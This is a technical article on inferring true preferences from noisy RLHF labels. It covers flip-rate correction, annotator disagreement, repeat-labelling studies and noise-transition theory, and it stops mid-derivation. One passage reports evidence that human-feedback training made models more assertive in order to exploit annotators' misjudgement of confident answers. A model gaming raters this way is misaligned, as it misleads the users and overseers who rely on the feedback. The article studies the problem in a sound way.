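# Recovering the original human preference from noisy preference labels

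## Preference labels and what noise does to them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person liked better. Developers of large language models collect thousands of these labels and train on them, because a model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably do what its users ask. This practice is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It developed from preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

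Many preference labels are wrong because annotators tire, misread, click the wrong button or believe a confident but false answer. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) cites studies that put the share of noisy labels at 20 to 40%. Recovering the original preference means using the collected labels to infer the preferences people would have expressed without these errors. How well this can be done depends on how the errors arose and on what counts as an error. The literature uses the word "noise" for several different things.

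### From a pair of responses to a trained model

Collecting preference labels usually starts with a model that can already follow instructions to some degree. The model generates two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator compares them. For InstructGPT, an early and influential OpenAI system, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and used their rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

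Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Developers collect such comparisons in large part because comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The training data keeps only a triple of the prompt, the winner and the loser. It doesn't record how close the call was, or whether another annotator would have made the same choice.

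The quantity behind the triples is the preference function. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′,

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′, when there is no labelling error.

The probabilities of the two orders sum to one, P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1, so if nobody prefers either response, each order has probability 1/2.

Most training methods add an assumption about the shape of P, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and lets the preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

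P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A reward difference of 0 between two responses gives a preference of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 1.39 gives 0.8. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged, and no number of comparisons can determine that amount.

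Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, a limitation that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes for all additive score models. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by working with P directly instead of scores. The calculations for flipped labels below use only P, so they hold with or without Bradley–Terry.

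With the assumption in place, training can go by way of a reward model. This is a network, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, and developers fit it by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over the dataset, where y⁺ is the recorded winner and y⁻ the recorded loser. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to produce responses with high reward, less a penalty for straying from the model π₀ it started from. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It matters because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what the annotators saw.

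Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Substituting into the reward-model loss leaves

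−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ),

a loss that involves only the language model being trained and its starting point. Developers can minimise it like any classification loss.

Noise affects the two routes in similar ways. Both fit a probability to a yes-or-no outcome by maximum likelihood, and for any given pair the best-fitting probability is the frequency with which the labels favour y. If errors have shifted that frequency, the shifted value becomes the training target.

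### What a flipped label does

Let ε be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the true one, and suppose for now that ε is the same for every pair (uniform noise). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, and much of the later work build on this model. A label in favour of y can then come about in two ways. Either the annotator truly preferred y and the record is right, which has probability (1 − ε)P, or the annotator truly preferred y′ and the record is flipped, which has probability ε(1 − P). Write Q for the noisy preference function, the probability as it appears in the collected labels. Adding the two cases,

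Q = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

If P = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, then out of 100 labels on the pair, on average 68 favor y. Of these, 64 are correctly recorded choices of y and 4 are flipped choices of y′. This matches the formula, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 32 labels consist of 16 correctly recorded choices of y′ and 16 flipped choices of y.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives Q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2), so uniform flips shrink every preference's distance from 1/2 by the same factor. The pairs on which people agree most therefore move furthest, and a pair at exactly 1/2 does not move. As long as ε is below 1/2, the favoured response stays favoured. At ε = 1/2, Q is 1/2 for every pair and the labels carry no information about P.

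Uniform noise preserves the ranking within each pair but weakens the preference. This matters because reward differences are the log-odds of the preferences. The clean preference of 0.8 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39, while the noisy preference of 0.68 corresponds to 0.75, a little over half as much. For a pair at P = 0.99, the true difference is 4.60 and the noisy one is 1.35, less than a third. Since the shrinkage differs from pair to pair, no single rescaling of the rewards (or of β) can undo it.

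Random label flips can turn preferences that fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly into preferences that no such model fits. Suppose response A beats B with probability P = 0.8 and B beats C with P = 0.8. Under Bradley–Terry the reward differences add, so A beats C with P = 0.94. If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, these probabilities become 0.68, 0.68 and 0.76. But a Bradley–Terry model that matches the two 0.68s must predict 0.82 for A against C, so a reward trained on all three comparisons cannot match them all exactly. Liang and colleagues prove that the minimiser of the DPO loss under uniform flips gives ε + (1 − 2ε)P as its preference probability. This is correct for a single pair but can hold only approximately when three responses are compared with one another.

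This shift happens in DPO, where each label pulls on the model with a weight equal to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite outcome. Suppose the model is at the true preference of 0.8. A vote for y then has weight 0.2 and a vote for y′ has weight 0.8. With clean labels, 80 votes at 0.2 balance 20 votes at 0.8, so the model stays where it is. With flips, there are 68 votes at 0.2 (13.6 in total) and 32 at 0.8 (25.6), so the model falls to 0.68, where the pulls balance again. Liang and colleagues object to this weighting because a flipped label pulls hardest when the model has the pair right.

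If ε is known, the damage is reversible. Solving for P,

P = (Q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

and the example gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8, the value it started from. A wrong ε gives a wrong answer without any sign of trouble. Someone who guesses 0.1 gets (0.68 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.725, and someone who guesses 0.3 gets 0.95. Only a guess above 0.32 gives itself away, by returning a probability greater than one.

Even with the right ε, recovering the original preference from noisy labels takes more data to reach the same accuracy, because dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies any sampling error in Q, by a factor of 1.67 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 5 at a flip rate of 0.4. The same factor, 1/(1 − 2ε), appears in the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for their corrected version of the DPO loss. A dataset of triples also often has only one label per pair, which is not enough to estimate a frequency, so in practice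 the inversion has to take place inside the training of a model that pools many similar pairs.

### Three things called noise

The derivation assumed that a true label exists and that something reversed it, which describes an annotator's mistake. But "noise" can also mean randomness in the preference itself or disagreement between people, and applying the inverse formula to either of those does harm.

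**Randomness of choice.** A person who slightly prefers one answer will not choose it every time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that, at each choice, the person perceives the reward of each response plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. Economists and psychologists had used this assumption for decades to describe choices between ways of travelling or between faint stimuli. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability P of choosing y over y′ is exactly σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), so P already includes this randomness before any labelling error occurs.

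Noise can change a large share of preference labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They labelled 300,000 pairs of responses, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts, in two ways. The noiseless label always favoured the response with the higher reward, while the noisy label was drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability. The two labels differed for 33.6% of the pairs.

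Every label in that experiment was drawn from P itself, so the flip rate in the formula is zero. An observer who took the noiseless labels for the truth would still report an error rate of one in three, with the "errors" concentrated on close pairs. That rate depends on the scale of the rewards, since a larger scale makes the choices more decisive and a smaller one brings them closer to coin tosses. It therefore doesn't measure how often human annotators waver, but it does show that a third of the labels can favor the lower-scoring response in a dataset that contains no errors. When the researchers trained smaller reward models on the drawn labels, the gain from adding more comparisons kept roughly the form it had with noiseless labels, with a slightly looser fit. They suspect that this kind of noise takes more data to average out.

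Under this meaning, "the original preference" is P, and there is nothing to undo. Some writers want only the noiseless ordering, meaning which response scores higher, and they can get it by checking whether P exceeds 1/2. But deleting the minority votes is a mistake. In the example of 100 labels, 32 went to y′. Removing them discards 16 honest choices along with 16 errors, keeps the 4 errors that favoured y, and leaves a preference of 1. The true preference was 0.8, so the untreated labels, at 0.68, were closer.

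In an annotator error, the annotator preferred one response but the recorded label shows the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists typical sources: longer answers look more helpful, fluent answers look more correct, and an annotator's standards drift over time. "Original" has its most natural meaning here, the label the annotator would have given with care and attention. The inverse formula is designed for this case, provided the errors are uniform.

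The flip rate ε is probably not the same for every pair of responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in preference data is typically instance-dependent, with more of it on complex or ambiguous prompts, so ε becomes a function of the prompt and the two responses. Liang and colleagues defend the uniform assumption as the standard one in research on noisy labels. They add that a flip rate depending on the true label's class, a common complication elsewhere, makes no difference here, because swapping the positions of the two responses swaps the classes. That argument is sound, but it doesn't cover a flip rate that depends on content. If annotators reliably mistake a polished wrong answer for a good one, ε exceeds one half on those pairs, so the majority is wrong and collecting more votes only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

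A few labeling errors can be detected without knowing the true preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a record as an annotation error when it contradicts itself, for example when the annotator's chosen response is graded "normal" and the rejected one "good". This check catches only errors that produce such a contradiction. It can't find any in records that contain only a prompt, a winner and a loser, because they have no grades to compare with the choice.

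**Disagreement between people.** In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) define the preference P as the fraction of annotators who think y is better than y′. P = 0.8 may mean that 80 people in 100 always prefer y and the other 20 always prefer y′, with no labeling mistakes. It may also mean that each of the 100 chooses y 80% of the time. Pooled labels look the same in both cases. The difference appears only when the same people label the same pair twice. In the first case everyone repeats their answer, and in the second about a third of them change it.

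*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues against treating all disagreement as measurement error, because disagreement can come from an ambiguous prompt, different readings of the instructions or different values. Suppose a developer attributes the 20 dissenters in the divided population to a flip rate of 0.2 and applies the inverse formula. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1, which leaves no minority in the estimate. The textbook risks the same mistake because it separates label noise from preference ambiguity but then describes label noise as annotators who "make mistakes or disagree".

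When a population is divided, "the original preference" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of people who prefer each option, which error-free pooled labels already give, or what each person prefers, which nobody can recover from pooled labels without a record of who gave each one. The share also depends on whose preferences are collected. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Correcting every error their 40 contractors made would therefore recover only those contractors' preferences.

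### The recovery problem

With errors set apart from the other two, the problem has a precise form. The collected labels follow a noisy preference function

Q(y ≻ y′ | x) = ε(x, y, y′) + (1 − 2ε(x, y, y′)) · P(y ≻ y′ | x),

and the task is to find P. P may contain random choice and disagreement, and a correct method leaves both in place. Each pair supplies one observable number, Q, and has two unknowns, P and ε. A noisy preference of 0.68 is what one would see with P = 0.68 and no errors, with P = 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.2, or with unanimous annotators and a flip rate of 0.32. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Without some assumption about ε, P is not identifiable, however many labels one collects. Uniform noise shrinks the gap to a single unknown number for the whole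 dataset. Instance-dependent noise leaves a separate unknown for every pair.

The equation also assumes that some P existed before the annotator answered. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this for part of the data. They argue that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But the same kind of variation can come from a person who has no view, or who responds to the wording or the order of presentation, and a random-choice model does not distinguish these cases.

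## How often annotators err, and whether they hold a stable preference

Papers on noisy preference labels often quote two error ranges, 19 to 37% for human labels and 20 to 40% for labels used in alignment. Both ranges come mostly from counting how often two judges disagree, which is different from the flip rate ε. If either range measured ε, recovering the original preference would be much easier, because correcting for a known uniform ε takes one line of algebra.

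### Where the usual error rates come from

The range of 19 to 37% comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, a chatbot test with 80 two-part questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers of six models. Among votes that named a winner, two randomly chosen labellers agreed on the same question 81% of the time and disagreed 19% of the time. With ties as a third possible answer, they agreed 63% of the time and disagreed 37% of the time.

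These disagreement rates were calculated without an answer key, but *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) treats them as error rates. It defines a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's preference, and cites MT-Bench for the noise rate of crowd workers. The MT-Bench researchers, however, had classed their labellers as experts, more skilled than the average crowd worker. The 37% rate is also a poor guide to datasets without ties, because it includes every case where one person called a draw and another picked a winner.

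Gao and colleagues also state the 20 to 40% range and support it with a table of rates from earlier work. Only the MT-Bench row concerns human labellers. The rest concern AI judges and reward models, with rates such as 22% for an AI judge comparing summaries and 34.8% for a reward model comparing answers from WebGPT, a question-answering system. For the AI judge on MT-Bench, the table gives 15 to 34%, which is how often GPT-4 disagreed with the human labellers (it agreed with them 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them). The human votes were taken as correct, and by that standard GPT-4 made fewer errors than the humans did.

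Simple arithmetic explains this odd result. Suppose one response is plainly better, so that everyone would prefer it with due care, and two annotators each err 20% of the time, independently. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They agree on 68% of such pairs and disagree on 32%, although each errs on only 20%. In general, two annotators with error rate ε agree on a clear-cut pair with probability

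1 − 2ε(1 − ε),

so an agreement of 81% corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. A judge that never erred would match one of these annotators 89% of the time, more often than they match each other. On the same assumptions, GPT-4's 85% would put its own error rate near 6%.

Those assumptions are strong. Two annotators who make no errors also agree 68% of the time on a pair with P = 0.8, because each actually prefers the less popular response one time in five. If P = 0.8 and the flip rate is 0.2, the noisy preference is 0.68 and agreement falls to 56%. Shared errors raise agreement instead, because annotators who believe the same confidently stated falsehood choose the same wrong response.

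The MT-Bench researchers collected some evidence on how much of the disagreement was error. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's judgement. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%, and kept it in the remaining two-thirds or so.

These measurements all date from 2023, when the models compared included LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. Newer measurements vary too much to give a single human error rate. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 prompts, even with a tie option. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967, which leaves almost nothing to correct. Agreement was much lower in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), where 50 people recruited online compared responses from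 Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators reported for the dataset. If new and old annotators behave alike, 56% agreement corresponds to a noisy preference of 0.68, but this does not determine the flip rate.

Careful relabelling gives a closer estimate of the error rate. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their own laboratory relabel 160 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset, and treated the majority judgment as correct. The majority contradicted the original label in 25% of pairs. In another 25%, the majority judged both responses bad, an option the original annotators did not have.

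Some of the contradicted labels are mistakes. In one, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities, but the annotator chose a response that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. But the three relabellers agreed only moderately among themselves (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), so the 25% also includes some of their errors and tastes. When Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs with low agreement, they attributed 28% to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds, such as how much harm is too much. Hardly any of that disagreement came from the accidental errors that the flip model describes.

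### The same person, asked twice

Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes both differences of taste between people and the need for an expert. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged pairs of responses to questions they had themselves put to ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on their personal memories and the other did not, so no expert could have judged with more authority. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% for responses they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better".

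The sample was small, with 75 comparisons from ten people. A rough 95% interval for the 68% runs from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A second answer of "about the same" also counted as a change. Still, the researchers thought the slight preferences were too unreliable to use when testing their reward model.

The arithmetic for two annotators also applies to one annotator answering on two occasions. If a person independently picks their usual favourite 80% of the time on each occasion, their two answers will match 68% of the time. So the result corresponds to departing from the favourite in about one answer out of five.

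*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons, with six comparisons repeated in every session, according to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). For some of the repeated comparisons, people departed from their own most common choice 10 to 18% of the time. They were almost as inconsistent as people choosing between two chatbot answers, even though deciding who gets a kidney is a weightier matter.

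Neither study can say whether a changed answer was a slip or an honest change of mind, since both leave the same record.

Annotators waver less in some tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and showed some pairs again after a long delay in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first. Yet the annotators agreed poorly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. One point is a generous tolerance on a five-point scale, but people who nearly repeat their own ratings and still disagree with each other are probably applying different standards, which more careful annotation would not reconcile.

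### Errors that follow a pattern

Under uniform noise, the flip rate is the same for easy and hard pairs. People in the kidney study wavered more on comparisons they found difficult, and on MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two models widened. Both findings could mean that the flip rate rises with difficulty, but they are also consistent with a flip rate of zero. P is near 1/2 for close pairs, so agreement falls on them even if nobody errs.

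Factual errors allow a cleaner test because they can be checked independently of annotators' judgments. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness skewed the rate of factual errors that annotators perceived in it. Factuality also had too little influence on overall preference scores. These errors depend on style, so they don't cancel out over many labels, and a model can learn to exploit them. The paper offers preliminary evidence that models do, since training on human feedback disproportionately raised the assertiveness of their outputs.

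Developers now get many labels from AI judges, and the MT-Bench researchers ran a similar test of how length affects such judges. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. All the judges they tested were prone to prefer the padded version, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others. Most judges also favoured whichever of two similar answers came first, and only GPT-4 kept its verdict in more than 60% of cases when the answers were swapped. Newer judges may do better, but older datasets still contain labels from that generation of judges.

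Labels can also show a pattern because annotators lacked an option. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators who face two harmful or two irrelevant responses, and can't reject both, must choose arbitrarily or by some trivial detail. Such cases made up a quarter of their sample.

Correcting such data with an average flip rate adjusts too much for pairs with few label errors and too little for pairs with many. Suppose the rate is 0.05 on easy pairs, 0.35 on hard ones, and 0.2 on average. An easy pair with P = 0.9 then has a noisy preference of 0.86, and the inverse formula with ε = 0.2 turns this into 1.1, an impossible probability. A hard pair with P = 0.7 has a noisy preference of 0.56, which the same formula turns into 0.6.

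### Noise in the response and noise in the preference

People may change their answers because they make errors in answering or because their preference itself is unstable. Keswani and colleagues simulated both causes. Their simulated person scores each option by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results, so that u(x) = w·x. For a chatbot answer, the features might be accuracy, warmth and length.

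With **response noise**, the weights are fixed, and a random disturbance η with standard deviation σ is added to the difference in scores, so the person picks x over x′ if u(x) − u(x′) + η > 0. With **preference noise**, the person draws new weights for every comparison, around an average w\* and with variance σ²/d for each of the d features, and then picks the option with the higher score.

The two kinds of noise leave different traces. Write δ for the list of feature differences x − x′, ‖δ‖ for its length, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. With normally distributed disturbances, and with w\* as the fixed weights in the first case, the probability of choosing x is

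Φ(w\*·δ / σ) under response noise, and

Φ(√d · w\*·δ / (σ‖δ‖)) under preference noise.

If every difference between the two options doubles, a preference probability of 0.84 rises to 0.98 under response noise, because the better option is easier to recognize. Under preference noise it stays at 0.84, because ‖δ‖ doubles along with w\*·δ. For example, someone who can't decide how much warmth should count against accuracy doesn't find the choice easier when one answer is far warmer and the other far more accurate.

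In the simulations, an algorithm that chose each question for its expected information learned faster than one that chose questions at random, even under heavy response noise. Under preference noise, where the weights themselves vary, it lost this advantage in most settings. The Bradley–Terry model is a response-noise model because its scores are fixed. If the weights vary, an average preference still exists, but fitting one fixed score to each response can misstate people's certainty about a pair.

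Annotators' preferences can also change permanently during labelling. In the kidney study, many participants weighted the patients' features quite differently from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues also cite research in which people facing an unfamiliar choice form their preferences by making the first few decisions. An annotator's early and late labels may then reflect different original preferences.

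### Whether there was a preference to recover

Ghafouri, Choi, Dey and Ferrara draw on survey research to question whether every label reflects a preference. Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on several issues. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. Ghafouri et al. sort labels into four kinds. A genuine preference is stable. A constructed preference is real at the time but depends on what the question brings to mind. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the labeling task, such as an annotator not reading a response.

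One study looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in two datasets: PRISM, where people scored model responses in conversation, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. PRISM had 683 pairs in which one person had scored responses to near-identical prompts, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. That figure overstates the instability, because the responses differed in just over half of the 136 pairs, and people may reasonably score different responses differently. The prompt, response and model were all the same in 44 of the pairs.

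In one of the 44 cases, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. This sorting depends heavily on their view of the content. They reasoned that nobody can hold a real preference about a greeting, so they treated a large swing on a greeting as a non-attitude, and they classed all 18 cases with generic content that way. They acknowledge that these classifications are interpretations. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample includes only inconsistent cases.

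The PluriHarms data include three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 observations on these pairs, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, individuals' two ratings differed widely in 22% of cases, but the mean ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences cancel with enough raters. Two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had means of 79.6 and 64.7, and more raters would only make that 15-point gap more certain. If the two requests really are equivalent, as one researcher judged, the wording created the gap.

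### What the 18.6% measures

The best-known figure from the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from PluriHarms and uses a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

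inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same annotator's ratings.

An annotator with a ratio well below 1 rates prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts picked at random, which the researchers take as a sign of a structured preference. They think a ratio near 1 suggests that the preference is weak or absent. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than annotators above it did, and the correlation between annotators' ratios and their mean ratings was −0.65. If inconsistency were just random error around a shared opinion, the two groups would have the same mean rating.

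The ratio is a flawed measure of consistency because it compares ratings of different prompts, and prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose someone rates five self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because they get worse in that order. The large variance may push the ratio close to 1, although this person might give the same ratings a week later. A second annotator who gives all five prompts 90, and scores other themes low, gets a ratio of zero, so the filter keeps this annotator and removes the first. Uniformly high scores within a theme lower the ratio, which may also explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

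The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt to get majority verdicts, using a rating of 50 as the threshold for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Small panels can also get the majority view wrong by chance. If 55% of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time, though repeated draws average out some of this.

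The verdict on a sizeable minority of prompts depends on whose ratings are counted. This is a problem for anyone who trains on majority labels, but the data don't establish which verdict was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model. Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no distinct group of bad annotators to exclude, and demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of it.

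### The case for a latent preference

The opposing view holds that a preference exists before the question is asked and that each label is a noisy reading of it. On this view the field already has the tools it needs, because one can add parameters for each annotator and each item to a Bradley–Terry model until it fits whatever pattern the inconsistencies have. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but argue that a developer should discard a non-attitude, ask again more carefully about a constructed preference, and repair the task that produced an artifact. A single noise model with more parameters treats all three as differing only in degree.

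Wu tested what annotators know about their own choices. After choosing the better of two responses, participants were asked to explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, they were shown the response they had rejected and told they had selected it. They failed to detect the swap in 91% of 200 swapped trials. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

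Participants may still have had a real preference and then forgotten which text they had picked, since the text was unfamiliar and the page showed one response without the other beside it. Some who reported nothing wrong did write reasons that fit their original choice. The experiment casts more doubt on the common safeguard of having annotators explain their choices than on latent preferences, because most of these participants explained a choice they had not made.

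Both sides are probably right about different pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better, and they attribute the instability to value-laden, ambiguous or trivial content. Some pairs therefore have no original preference to recover. The labels collected on such a pair still have a frequency Q, and a correction formula will still convert it into a value for P, but that value reflects the wording, the order of presentation and the annotator's mood that day.

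### People who want different things

Pooling labels from people with different values creates the opposite risk, that a method removes real preferences. In a 2024 paper on distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the data given to the model. Examples include an annotator's values and their reading of the instructions. Different annotators may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable.

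Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a direct answer and 40% always prefer a clarifying question first, a difference in criteria that Yeh and colleagues observed among their relabellers. Two random annotators then agree 52% of the time, the same rate as two annotators who each err 40% of the time on a clear-cut pair. Someone who assumes the disagreement comes from errors will correct the minority's labels, as with the 20 dissenters earlier, and train a model that never asks a clarifying question. The 40% who prefer one will always get the behaviour they like less, and the corrected data will contain no evidence that the model could have adapted to the user.

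If the dataset records who gave each label, a second pair that tests the same taste can show whether the dissenting 40% made errors or hold a different value. Only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of annotators would dissent on both pairs if the errors were independent, whereas all 40% would if they hold a different value.

Such divisions seem to be common. Wu cites work in which annotators' preferences diverged systematically rather than at random on more than 30% of examples. The personal-memory study shows how pooling hides these divisions. Under its ordinary instructions, participants preferred the response with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. These pooled figures look like indifference even though, in at least 291 of the 673 comparisons where participants chose a winner, they found it much better.

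These strong preferences were also partly predictable. A reward model trained on the participants' judgements picked the preferred response 72.8% of the time for people it had not seen, against an average of 58.8% for ready-made reward models given the same memories. Labels that general-purpose reward models predicted poorly therefore contained information about what people wanted. There is probably more to find, because if people repeat a strong preference 73.9% of the time, a model that always predicted their usual favourite would be right about 85% of the time, by the arithmetic used earlier.

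When annotators are divided, the right response depends on why. If they hold different values, a developer can represent both groups or personalise the model. If they interpret "helpful" differently, the instructions need rewriting. Repeating questions cannot distinguish these cases, because each person answers consistently in both.

Having annotators judge some items twice can show whether they consistently disagree with each other or change their own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. By their estimate, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is too few to judge individuals precisely. With 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 68% could be off by 20 points either way. Pooled across a whole dataset, the repeats would be enough to estimate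 overall consistency. But most widely used preference datasets have annotators judge each item only once, so their self-consistency is unknown.

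## Theory: carrying label-noise correction over to preference pairs

Most preference datasets hold only one label per pair, so the correction for flipped labels has to go into the training loss. Researchers had already developed such losses for classification with noisy labels, and most corrections for preference data use them with little change.

### Learning classes from wrong labels

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird set out the basic model, random classification noise, in 1988. A learner sees examples from two classes, and each label is flipped independently with the same probability, which is below one half. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) lets the flip probability depend on the true class. For example, people reporting spam might wrongly report 5% of their good mail and miss 30% of the spam.

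A noise transition matrix collects these rates, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. If ρ₊ is the flip rate for positive examples and ρ₋ the rate for negative ones, the rows are

(1 − ρ₊, ρ₊) for a truly positive example, and

(ρ₋, 1 − ρ₋) for a truly negative one.

Natarajan and colleagues start from any loss and build a corrected one that equals it on average. Take a fixed prediction, and let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be its loss if the label is positive or negative. The corrected losses c₊ and c₋ must average out, over the random flips, to the loss on the true label:

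(1 − ρ₊)c₊ + ρ₊c₋ = ℓ₊

ρ₋c₊ + (1 − ρ₋)c₋ = ℓ₋

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ρ₋ and the second by ρ₊, then subtracting, removes c₋ and gives

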